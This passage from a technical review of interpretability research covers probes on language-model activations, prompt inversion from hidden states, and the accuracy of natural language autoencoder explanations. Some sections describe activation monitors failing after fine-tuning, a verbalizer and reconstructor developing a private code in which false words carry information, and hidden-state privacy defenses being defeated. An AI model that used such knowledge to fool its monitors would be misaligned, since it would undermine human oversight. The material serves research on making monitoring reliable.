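The table omits a failed setup with 512 words and no extra weight on rare ones. The heads reached a low training loss, but fresh probes could read nothing new from the activations. Most words are absent from most windows of text, so a head can do well by almost always predicting "absent". For a word that occurs in 1 percent of windows, a head that ignores the activation and always gives a probability of 1 percent has an average loss of only 0.056 nats. Reading the activation can't lower the loss by more than that, so training puts little pressure on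 the model to encode the word.

Dingeto fixed this by multiplying the loss on windows that contain a word by the inverse of the word's frequency, up to a factor of 100. In the example, the best head that ignores the activation then has a loss of about 1.4 nats, so ignoring the activation no longer gives a low loss. In the 64-word runs, which isolate the effect of the extra weight, fresh probes with $w$ at 0.1 reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 with it and 0.79 to 0.81 without it, about the same as the control. The heads' loss alone would not have revealed the failure in the runs without the extra weight.

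The added loss for 64 words could be zero (the 95 percent interval runs from −0.015 to 0.034 nats). For 512 words, the added loss lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 13 to 18 percent, which is a lot for a language model. Dingeto attributes this to fitting 512 targets into 768 dimensions. That may be right, but the 512-word run also gave the heads ten times as much weight as the 64-word run, and the table has no run with 512 words and a low weight. It is therefore still unclear how much keeping many details raises the loss.

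It is also unclear whether details compete for space. When Dingeto trained heads for only some of the details in the stories, accuracy on the others fell from 0.21–0.27 to 0.10–0.15, close to chance. This drop comes from one set of stories and one starting point, and it didn't happen on Pythia, where words without heads stayed at the control's level in all eight runs.

### After the heads are gone

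Dingeto then trained the 64-word Pythia model further without heads, on a different collection of web text, and fitted fresh probes at several points.

| Steps without heads | Word presence, AUC | Same, control | Word eight back, accuracy | Same, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.77–0.80 | 99% | 12% |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.77–0.80 | 32% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.77–0.80 | 18% | 12% |
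| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.77–0.79 | 17% | 14% |

About three quarters of the gain disappeared in the first 250 steps. Further training on new text from the original collection gave nearly the same result, so the change of text wasn't the cause. Applying the heads' loss at every tenth step preserved much of the gain, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 and an accuracy of 89 percent after 2,000 steps.

Luo and colleagues found much more durable information in models trained on their artificial grammar. When they continued training the models on text that used only half of the spellings, the models soon stopped producing the other half. But the models' activations continued to represent those spellings as equivalent to the permitted ones for orders of magnitude more steps.

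Luo and colleagues attribute the eventual loss to random drift in the weights, and they have good evidence for this. With Adam, the optimizer they used, each step changes a weight by about the learning rate $\eta$. In $t$ steps, a weight moves about $\eta t$ if the steps all point the same way, but only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if they point in random directions. Reaching a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$ in the first case and $1/\eta^2$ in the second. When they varied the learning rate, the number of steps needed to change the output scaled as $1/\eta$, while the number needed to change the activations scaled as $1/\eta^2$, as expected from random drift.

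The words that RECAP had made readable faded fast, more likely because next-token training overwrote them than because of weight decay, a standard technique that pulls all weights toward zero. Dingeto found that swapping this content barely changed the model's behavior, so the next-token loss does little to preserve it. Luo and colleagues found that weight decay can speed up forgetting, but it acts over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. At the settings of Dingeto's original Pythia training, that is a million steps.

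Random drift could still explain the decay Dingeto reported, because drift can be much faster outside the grammar. In a model that Luo and colleagues trained on English and French and then on English alone, the activations for French began to deteriorate after only about 100 steps. Their learning-rate test could show whether Dingeto's decay came from drift or overwriting. At a third of the learning rate, decay that took three times as many steps would point to overwriting, and decay that took nine times as many would point to drift.

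These results make it risky to treat a probe ceiling as a fixed property of a model. Two versions of Pythia-160M that differ by a few hundred steps of ordinary training can have very different ceilings for the same words, though few people would expect that training to matter.

### Probes that go stale

Dingeto fitted new probes at every step count in the table. With the original probes, scores would also have fallen because the directions in which a model encodes a detail move during training. In Dingeto's tests, old probes were near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. They were also at chance on models trained from a different random starting point.

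The repair needs no labels. One runs the same texts through the old and new models, which gives pairs of activations $h_i$ and $h'_i$, and finds the matrix $A$ and offset $c$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \lVert A h'_i + c - h_i \rVert^2 .$$

The old probe then reads $Ah' + c$ instead of $h'$. With about 7,000 pairs, this affine map restored the original performance in all nine of Dingeto's cases. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance.

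A successful repair also shows that the information was still linearly readable in the new model. If the old probe has weights $w$ and offset $b$, then

$$w \cdot (A h' + c) + b = (A^\top w) \cdot h' + (w \cdot c + b),$$

and the right-hand side is just another linear probe on the new activations. A fresh probe with enough data should do at least as well. The converse is also useful: if no linear probe can read the detail from the new activations, no affine map can rescue the old one. Fitting a fresh probe is therefore enough to tell a stale reader from a change in what is linearly readable.

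Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found the same pattern in two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning lowered the AUC of old probes by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the method. Fresh probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC, and an affine repair succeeded in all 111 cases that needed one. The criterion for success was fairly low, either recovering half the lost AUC or exceeding 0.70, but recovery was often nearly complete. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that even after fine-tuning aimed at a probe's own score, the old probe can fail while a fresh one still works.

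In Duan's study, the probes that fine-tuning most often degraded were those that detect personal information, such as concrete contact details, in a text. Their performance dropped sharply in 57 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan suggests that fine details lie in directions with little variance, which training displaces more easily than the directions that carry broad themes. This would matter a great deal for measuring specifics, but some of the fine-tuning was meant to change how the models handle personal information, so the comparison is confounded.

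Dingeto infers from the affine repairs that probes should also transfer between different models. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) tests this on six models from four families. Alpman and Altun aligned each pair of models with a rotation fitted on 600 unlabeled sentences. After transfer, their simplest probes kept 94 to 99.5 percent of their above-chance AUC on several properties of the input. More flexible maps fitted the paired sentences better, but probes transferred through them did worse, because these maps shrink some directions far more than others and so distort the direction the probe uses.

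Rotation works surprisingly well here, given that it only partly works for Dingeto. This may be because Alpman and Altun used yes-or-no properties, such as whether a prompt is harmful, which require only one direction to line up, whereas telling 20 names apart takes up to 19. Their results are encouraging for probes that read gist, but they didn't test whether a probe for names or numbers would still work after rotation.

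### When fresh probes fail too

Newly trained probes also fail after Dingeto trains a model to pull its activations toward their own reconstructions. At every strength tested and in all three runs, probes could no longer read details they had previously read, while next-token prediction stayed as good as before, a result Dingeto calls collapse.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the reconstruction of an activation $h = p + r$ always recovers $p$ and loses $r$. The squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction is then $\lVert r \rVert^2$, and the model can reduce it only by shrinking $r$, along with any detail stored there. If shrinking $r$ also removed the name, the model must have been getting the name from other positions, since its predictions didn't get worse.

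Dingeto's conclusion that the details are gone is likely right wherever training pushed $r$ to zero. If training only made $r$ small, the details would still be there, but a linear probe would need very large weights to read them. Most fitting methods penalize large weights, so the probe could fail even though the code is linear. Rescaling the activations before fitting the probe would help rule this out.

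The details could also be in a form that no linear probe can read. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) gives an example from recurrent networks, an older design that compresses a whole sequence into one vector. Small networks with 64 numbers stored sequences in layers, like an onion. Linear probes and ordinary neural-network probes, which predicted all the tokens at once, couldn't decode the sequences, but a probe that identified one token, subtracted its contribution and then moved on to the next was able to. Larger networks, with 256 numbers or more, used linear codes for position, which suggests that networks use the onion code when the vector has little room for what it must store. Dingeto's vectors also have 256 numbers and had only a few details to store, so an onion code seems unlikely there. It is more plausible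 for a vector that has to summarize a page of web text.

The same doubt applies to the details that faded after the heads were removed. Dingeto is more careful here and claims only that the words could no longer be linearly decoded.

Synthetic stories allow a more direct test, which Dingeto doesn't report. The test changes only the place in a story, for example from "forest" to "market", and compares the two versions' activations at the fixed sentence. If the activations are identical, no method can recover the place from them. If they differ, they still depend on the place, and the size of the difference can be compared with the differences caused by changing the filler text. A much smaller difference would be hard to use in practice, but it would show that the probe had missed information that was still there.

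## Recovering the input text with stronger decoders

If two stories differ only in where they take place, a transformer will almost certainly produce different activations for them, however early the place appears. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved this for nearly all transformers of the usual design in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). They also built an algorithm that recovers prompts exactly from activations, and conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. Their algorithm reads one activation for every token in the prompt, whereas Dingeto's seemingly contradictory inference that most specifics are largely absent rests on a 6 percent probe score from a single activation. Decoders that read a single activation recover a good deal of a short text and much less of a long one.

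### Distinct texts have distinct activations

Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final-layer activation at the last token of a prompt $s$, in a model with weights $\theta$. The theorem is that, after any fixed number $T$ of gradient descent steps,

$$s \neq s' \;\implies\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

holds with probability one, for all prompts that fit in the context window. The vocabulary and the window must be finite, the initial weights must come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and the step sizes must lie between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. Attention, normalization and smooth activation functions such as GELU qualify. ReLU, which has a kink at zero, does not.

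The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a plane. To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues need one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in the last token, they choose weights that pass its embedding through. If the first difference comes earlier, they set one attention head to attend almost entirely to that position and copy its token forward. Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair collides is also zero. Training doesn't create collisions either, because a gradient step can't map a region of weights with volume onto a set without any.

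von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer and to optimizers such as Adam, provided the weights are exact real numbers and training involves no clipping or rounding.

The theorem puts no lower limit on the distance between two activations, so Nikolaou and colleagues measured the distances directly. They counted two activations as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. Among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and code, which make about 5 billion pairs, they found no collisions in any model. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the layers and 0.620 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave about 343 billion pairs for Gemma-3-1B, again with no collisions.

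Neither test compares two long texts that differ in one name far from the end, which is the case that matters most for recovering specifics. The first test uses randomly chosen prompts, which differ almost everywhere, and the second varies the last token, which should be the easiest change to distinguish. Von Strauss estimates how far an activation moves per changed token by dividing the distance between two random texts' activations by the number of positions at which the texts differ, but this doesn't measure the effect of changing one token either.

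### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, needs the model itself and the activations at every position of one layer. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on one candidate token after another until one reproduces that activation. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|\mathcal{V}|$ tokens, this takes at most $T|\mathcal{V}|$ trials. SIPIT uses gradients to try promising candidates first.

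On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits, SIPIT made no errors on ten-token prompts and tested only about 270 of the roughly 128,000 possible tokens at each position.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower variant on GPT-2 Small, with the same access to the model and to last-layer activations at every position. At each position, they start with an arbitrary embedding and adjust it by gradient descent until the model's activation approaches the target. They then look up the nearest real tokens and test them in order. With 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidates, they recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and up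 to 10,000 candidates, a fifth of the vocabulary, they recovered 97.5 percent. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered every prompt and was 27 to 47 times faster.

Słowikowski and Majewski's method made most of its errors on commas and on words such as "the", "and" and "of", whose embeddings lie close together. It recovered names, technical terms and digits almost perfectly, which is the opposite of a verbalizer's error pattern. Its errors are also easy to detect without the original text, while a verbalizer's output contains no comparable sign that a name is wrong. After a wrong token, the later activations stop matching, and the accumulated mismatch ends up about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct recovery.

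But both methods use each activation only to identify the token at its own position, with all earlier tokens already known. They recover a name from the activation at the name's own position, so their success doesn't show that the name can be read from the last activation. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the last activation alone determines the prompt, but they leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work. Trying every 20-token prompt on GPT-2 would take about $10^{94}$ runs.

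Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, wrongly describes SIPIT as working from a single activation, but also reports an experiment that shows how much the number of activations matters. Bell trained decoders of nearly the same design on activations from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. A decoder that received one activation per token reproduced 94 percent of 32-token texts exactly and got 99.8 percent of tokens right. A decoder that received only the last activation reproduced none exactly and got 7.8 percent of tokens right. Some of those correct tokens were probably guesses, since a decoder can put common words in likely places. Bell did not measure how many tokens the decoder would get right without the activation.

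### Writing out the text from one activation

The most thorough attempt to read a whole text from one activation is Rep2Text, by Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*. It takes the activation $h$ at the last token and passes it through an adapter, a small trained network that produces $k$ vectors in the format of a second language model's word embeddings:

$$x_i = \text{LN}\big(W_s h + g_i\, m_i(h)\big), \qquad i = 1, \dots, k.$$

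Here $m_i(h)$ is the $i$-th part of the output of a network with one hidden layer, $g_i$ is a learned weight, $W_s$ adjusts the activation's size when the two models use different sizes, and LN is a normalization. The second model, the decoder, receives these vectors and an instruction, then writes out the text. Zhao and colleagues usually freeze the decoder and train the adapter on 640,000 Wikipedia passages to maximize the probability of the original text. The adapter works best when $k$ equals the number of tokens in the passage.

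They trained a separate adapter for each length and tested it on new passages. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words between the original and the reconstruction, and ROUGE-2 the overlap in word pairs. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged how well the reconstruction preserved names and other entities, and whether it preserved the topic. The model in each row both produced the activations and decoded them.

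| Model | Tokens | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 10 | 8 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| | 16 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| | 32 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| | 64 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 10 | 16 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| | 128 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| | 256 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

Exact wording is lost first, then entities, and the topic lasts longest. By 128 tokens, the entity score has also dropped substantially. ROUGE-1 levels off at 0.30, but this may just be its floor, since any two long English texts share many common words.

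Two controls test how much of the text the decoder could have guessed without the activation. Zhao and colleagues trained one adapter on activations paired with unrelated texts, so that it could learn only what Wikipedia passages are generally like. On 16-token passages read from Mistral-7B, it scored 0.076 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words in common, compared with 0.474 for the adapter trained on matching texts. If 0.076 is the floor, the matched adapter covers 43 percent of the distance from there to a perfect reconstruction. Another adapter had to write the passage with its words in reverse order, where knowing what fluent English looks like helps little. It still scored 0.410, so most of the score comes from the activation.

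These controls can't distinguish details the decoder recovered from details it guessed from the gist. In one of the paper's examples, the source text introduces Phil LaMarr, born January 24, 1967, as an American actor, voice actor, comedian and writer. Vec2Text, an older method that Zhao and colleagues adapted for comparison, produced David A. Smith, born December 16, 1964, an American actor, voice actor and writer. The name and date are wrong, but the output still scores 0.43 on token overlap. Rep2Text averages 0.39 on 32-token passages from the same model, so a decoder might reach that average on formulaic texts without recovering any names. The entity score is more relevant but rather lenient, since GPT-4.1-mini rated entities slightly more generously than human judges did.

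Rep2Text sometimes recovers real specifics. It scored 0.94 on the same sentence, which it could hardly have done without recovering most of the name. In another example, it correctly produced a list of films submitted for the Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film, but changed the 37th awards to the 80th and 18 films to 14. These errors look much like an NLA's, even though Zhao and colleagues trained their adapter on the source text itself. Training a decoder to be accurate evidently doesn't stop it from filling gaps with plausible details.

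The best layer depends on the model. On 16-token passages, ROUGE-1 for Llama-3.1-8B peaks at 0.48 around layers 10 to 15 of 32 and falls to 0.40 by layer 30, while the entity score falls only from 0.75 to 0.69. Mistral-7B is most readable at layer 15 of 32. Gemma-7B has its best ROUGE-1 at layer 26 of 28. That score, 0.64, is higher than Llama's, but its entity score there, also 0.64, is lower, so recovering more words from a model doesn't always mean recovering more names. In the Llama models, reading an earlier layer than the released NLA does would improve the results only modestly.

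All these scores are lower bounds on how much of the input text can be recovered. A decoder with 72 billion parameters did no better than one with 3 billion, and fine-tuning the decoder raised ROUGE-1 by just 0.03, so the decoder is probably not the main limit. Doubling the training data from 320,000 to 640,000 passages still raised token overlap from 0.477 to 0.505.

Vec2Text revises its first guess by feeding it back into the source model, comparing the resulting activation with the target and editing the text, but 50 rounds of revision left the scores the same or slightly worse. SIPIT relies on the same comparison and succeeds because it has only one unknown token at a time. When 32 tokens are unknown, a mismatch shows that the guess is wrong but probably not which word to change.

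### Why exact recovery and a low probe score can both be true

Suppose a text consists of a name $n$ and everything else, $c$. Its activation can be written as

$$h(n,c) = g(c) + \delta(n,c),$$

where $g(c)$ is the average over all possible names and $\delta(n,c)$ is the shift that this particular name causes. Someone who has the model and knows $c$ can compute $h(n,c)$ for each of 20 names and pick the one that matches. This works even if the shifts are tiny and point in unrelated directions in different texts, as long as they differ by more than the noise.

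A linear probe has no access to $c$ and must apply the same weights to every text. It can find the name only if "Mia" shifts the activation in much the same direction whatever the story is about, and only if variation in $g(c)$ doesn't obscure that shift. The amount of usable information in the activation therefore depends on the decoder. A search that has the model and the rest of the text can recover the name fully, even if a linear probe without them recovers almost nothing.

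An NLA's verbalizer doesn't have the rest of the text either, so exact recovery by search is poor evidence that it could have read the name. Rep2Text is a much fairer comparison because it works under the same restriction, though it has the advantage of a nonlinear adapter trained on the right answers. Its results make it hard to argue that single activations generally lack specifics, at least for names within the last 16 tokens or so. Dingeto's conclusion could still hold for details hundreds of tokens back, where Rep2Text also does badly. A linear probe for the same words on the same activations would show how much of the difference from 6 percent comes from the stronger decoder and how much from the shorter texts.

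The smallest shift that still matters depends on precision. If two activations are a distance $m$ apart and noise moves each by at most $r$, they remain at least $m - 2r$ apart, so noise smaller than half the smallest gap can't cause a collision. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT tolerates errors up to half the gap between candidate tokens.

Ordinary rounding leaves whole texts easy to tell apart. von Strauss ran Llama and Qwen models in 16-bit arithmetic on prompts drawn from 100,000 texts and found no two with the same activation at any layer, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. That is still few, considering how coarse the rounding was. von Strauss spaced the 4-bit levels evenly over the range of the largest number in each layer, so a single outlier could push many ordinary values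 into the same level. (The 4-bit tests by Nikolaou and colleagues are a different matter, because they rounded the weights and not the activations.)

Added noise does more damage, and how much depends on the size of the model's activations relative to the noise. *DeepInvert* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B's activations were on average 6.5 times as large as the noise from one privacy defense, while Qwen3.5-27B's were only 1.5 times as large, and Qwen's text was harder to recover. Bell tested 1,536 noise settings across five models, and none hid the text without ruining the model's predictions. With every setting that preserved the next token at least half the time, an attacker could pick the right text from 50,000 candidates more than half the time.

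That is good evidence that the activations for different texts differ by more than tiny numerical amounts. Still, picking one text out of 50,000 takes only about 16 bits of information, which the topic and a few recent words could easily supply. A single name far back in the text could shift the activations by much less than the distance between two unrelated texts, and the same noise could hide that shift.

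### How much a vector could hold

A low score could also mean that a single vector cannot hold more detail. Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, tested this by adding a new token to a frozen model and adjusting only its embedding until the model, given that token alone, reproduced a chosen text. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced all 20 English passages of about 213 tokens and all 20 Spanish passages of about 237 tokens without an error. Smaller models did worse. GPT-2 reproduced none of the long passages, and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 4 of the 40.

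*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) took the same idea further. With one optimized vector, Llama-3.1-8B predicted book passages of up to 1,568 tokens with over 99 percent accuracy, given the correct preceding tokens at each step. The model's knowledge of English accounts for part of this result, so they also tested random words and reached 792 tokens. The vector reduced the model's total uncertainty by nearly the same amount in both cases, which suggests a fairly fixed capacity.

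The theoretical limit is higher still. A vector of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each can distinguish at most $2^{db}$ texts, so the longest arbitrary sequence it can hold is

$$L \le \frac{d\,b}{\log_2 |\mathcal{V}|}.$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, an activation of 4,096 16-bit numbers can encode at most about 3,860 arbitrary tokens from the vocabulary of 128,256. The model accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so some long prompts must share an activation, and the injectivity theorem stops applying on real hardware at those lengths. Most of those prompts would be gibberish that nobody will ever enter.

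Optimized vectors contain far more text than an activation seems to hold when a model reads a passage normally. From one activation of a 256-token passage, Rep2Text recovers the topic and little of the wording. Sastre and Rosá mention an intermediate case, 500xCompressor, which trains an encoder to compress a text into one token. It reaches a ROUGE-1 of about 0.6 on texts of roughly 200 tokens, but it stores the text in that token's keys and values at every layer, which provide more room than one vector. A model reading a text normally can retrieve details later, as in the lookback experiment, so the details don't need to be packed this tightly.

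The comparison isn't exact, because a memory token enters at the bottom of the network and every layer can process it, while only the later layers can process an activation at layer 20. The optimization also doesn't encourage a word to occupy the same direction in different vectors. Each vector starts from random numbers and is optimized for only one text, so a linear probe trained on many such vectors might recover hardly any words. Sastre and Rosá could not get the model, without further training, to do anything with the stored text except repeat it.

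## Text explanations compared with probes on the same activations

NLA explanations, like Rep2Text's reconstructions, often contain wrong names. Researchers use probes on the same activations to find out whether the correct names are missing from the activations or the explanations fail to recover them.

### How often explanations are right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims from each explanation and compared them with the text. Claims about themes were correct more often than claims about specific details. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, for a passage on Korean historical records, the explanation named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage doesn't mention. Claims that also appeared in the explanations for neighboring tokens were more likely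 to be true.

Claims about themes would probably score higher than claims about specific details even if the verbalizer were guessing, because "this is a historical text" is true of far more passages than "this mentions King Jungjong". A fair comparison would subtract the score expected from guessing for each kind of claim, as with probes.

Lek and colleagues checked four released NLAs and counted every claim that the source text contradicts or doesn't support. They also gave another language model the explanations without the source text. The model had to answer questions about the text's properties, such as its topic, tense or language, and pick the true continuation from ten candidates.

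| Model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 79% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 85% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 86% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 83% | 99% |

An explanation can evidently be useful even if most of its claims have no basis in the text, since the gist is often enough to pick the right continuation. Some of the unsupported claims may also be predictions. Before its main training, a verbalizer learns from summaries that describe what should come next in a text, and a prediction can be sensible even if nothing in the text so far supports it.

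### What the reconstruction depends on

False details can survive the verbalizer's training if the reconstructor ignores them. Dingeto tested how much it ignores, using 1,517 specific claims from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA's explanations of web text. For each claim, a language model rewrote the explanation with only that claim changed. The reconstructor then rebuilt the activation from both versions. If $z$ is the original explanation and $z_{\neg c}$ is the version with claim $c$ changed, the claim's effect is

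$$\Delta(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}) .$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the chance-corrected cosine between the rebuilt and original activations, with the average cosine for unrelated activations as the floor. The original explanations scored 0.84. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, about 32 claims, or 2.1 percent, were grounded. The share was 4.2 percent at 0.02 and 1.6 percent at 0.10.

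The 2 percent is a lower bound on the share of claims that the reconstruction depends on. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the reconstruction score detected it only 28 percent of the time. If the test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5 percent, though the control used a different procedure and topics may be easier to detect. The 2 percent does not measure accuracy, because a claim's truth does not determine whether it is grounded.

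This test may also miss details that make up too small a part of the vector. Suppose a name accounts for 1 percent of the activation's squared length and the reconstruction is perfect. Changing the name to one encoded in an unrelated direction lowers the cosine only from 1 to 0.99. This drop of 0.01 is half of Dingeto's lowest threshold, so the test would count the claim as ungrounded even though the activation encoded the name and the verbalizer and reconstructor both processed it perfectly.

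The rewriting also has to change only the intended claim. Dingeto's first editing model often changed more, and only 68 percent of its edits were valid. The extra changes made about seven times as many claims seem grounded. The model used for the final results made valid edits 99 percent of the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from the explanations instead of changing them. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction of the activation more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. They still suggest that plausible errors persist because they help the reconstruction, as when the name of the wrong Korean king helps rebuild an activation about Korean kings.

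No reconstruction score could guarantee true claims anyway, as Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves with a short argument. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ any one-to-one relabeling of texts, for example one that swaps "forest" and "market". If the verbalizer applies the relabeling and the reconstructor undoes it, then

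$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V .$$

The rebuilt activations are identical, but someone who takes the words at face value now reads about markets that were forests.

In Dingeto's synthetic stories, something like this happened without anyone intending it. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the explanation put her at a market with a mirror. Changing the correct word "Mia" in the explanation lowered the score by only 0.01, while changing the false words "market" and "mirror" lowered it by 0.10 and 0.11 respectively. Training had produced a private code between the verbalizer and reconstructor in which false words carried information. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not been trained with that verbalizer, the share of false details that counted as grounded fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent.

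Released NLAs seem to rely much less on private codes. Paraphrasing the Qwen NLA's explanations preserved 89 percent of the reconstruction score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translating explanations into French did little damage. Masking the content words left only 4 percent of the Qwen score. Dingeto takes this as evidence that the score depends on gist, but masking removes names along with the gist, so the changed-claim test is better evidence.

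### Storage gaps and readout gaps

Suppose a probe gets a share $p$ of some details right and the verbalizer gets a share $v$ of the same details right. The verbalizer's error rate is then

$$1 - v = (p - v) + (1 - p).$$

The first part, $p - v$, is a readout gap, because the probe recovered those details from the same activation. The second part is an upper bound on the storage gap, because a stronger probe might recover more.

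In Dingeto's marketplace stories, probes identified the partly decodable details correctly 55 to 72 percent of the time, while the verbalizer stated them correctly 15 to 26 percent of the time. At the midpoints of these ranges, the readout gap is about 43 percentage points and the storage gap is at most 37. Each detail had 10 to 20 options, so guessing would be right 5 to 10 percent of the time, and the verbalizer therefore conveyed very little about these details.

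The name in the original stories is an even clearer case, because the probe recovers it perfectly, which shows that the activation contains it. Yet the verbalizer got the name right in anywhere from 44 percent of stories in the worst run to 96 percent in the best. The runs differed only in their random starting point, so someone who judged the activation by the verbalizer's output could have reached very different conclusions about the same kind of model, depending on the run.

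For places and objects in those stories, by contrast, the verbalizer's errors look mostly like a storage gap, at least as far as a linear probe can detect. In the test where probes were confident about some 440 of 1,200 details, Dingeto also compared their answers with the verbalizer's claims. Of the 1,200 claims, 733 were false, but the confident probes contradicted only 27. Nearly all the other errors concerned details that the probes couldn't read confidently. If the confident probes were right whenever they agreed with the verbalizer, the verbalizer was right about only 7 percent of the remaining details, no better than guessing among 12 options.

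RECAP training closed both gaps in the synthetic stories by making the chosen details readable. New verbalizers then stated those details correctly almost every time. The training was less effective on Pythia-160M, where it made 64 common words readable. For the RECAP-trained model, 44 percent of the words that an NLA listed as occurring in the preceding 64 tokens were actually there, compared with 6 percent for an NLA on the ordinary model.

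The activations held enough information for higher precision than the verbalizer achieved. When set to find as many of the words as the verbalizer did, a fresh probe had a precision of about 0.80, meaning that 80 percent of the words it listed were actually present. The verbalizer's precision was 0.44 to 0.63 across several versions. Dingeto then redesigned the language model that served as the reader and trained a linear head on its internal state just before it began to write. This head reached a precision of 0.79 to 0.81, but the text that followed still reached only 0.56 to 0.63. Much of the information from Pythia had therefore reached the reader but was lost when the reader wrote its text. Neither using a larger reader nor directly rewarding true claims fixed this.

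The errors of the released Qwen NLA are harder to split this way. Dingeto attributes them to a storage gap because the probe ceiling is 6 percent. But the formula requires $p$ and $v$ to cover the same details, and a verbalizer selects which details to mention. It could state only the few it reads well, or invent many that nobody would think to probe for. A low average probe score doesn't show whether a particular name in an explanation was available in the activations.

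### Telling a true account from a close rival

Denamganaï avoids this problem by fixing the details in advance and giving every reader the same test. A language model wrote one or two sentences about some aspect of a real chatbot conversation, such as its topic or what the user asked for. The same model then wrote up to eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed, such as turning a reality-shifting adventure into a time-traveling one. The new words in a false version could not appear in the conversation, and a judge with access to the conversation had to prefer the true version regardless of which came first.

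A reader scores the true account and its rivals, and the lineup AUC is the share of rivals that score below the true account, with ties counting half. In some lineups, a reader can pick out the true account without using the evidence, for example if all the rivals share an odd edit. Denamganaï therefore repeats each test with evidence from a different conversation, uses that score as the floor in the usual correction, and calls the result the gain. A language model that read the Qwen NLA's explanations scored 0.615 with the right explanation and 0.563 with the wrong one, so its gain was (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563), or 12 percent. The floor matters a lot in this test. One reader had an AUC of 0.721 but still scored 0.699 with the wrong evidence.

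The table gives results for 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. In the easier test, the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations. For the last column, Denamganaï reworded the true account but not the alternatives, so a reader could not succeed just by preferring the original wording.

| Reader | Evidence | Which conversation? (AUC) | Gain against rivals | Gain, true account reworded |
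|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Transcript | 0.97 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model | NLA explanation | 0.86 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe | Activation | 0.86 | 17.3% | 4.9% |
| NLA reconstructor | NLA explanation | 0.79 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| NLA reconstructor | Activation | 0.80 | 17.7% | 2.4% |

All of these readers could usually identify the conversation an account described, but only the one with the transcript could reliably reject a close rival. Its score is near-perfect partly because rivals were included only if they had failed a similar check. In the last column, the probe's and the reconstructor's gains are too small to distinguish from zero.

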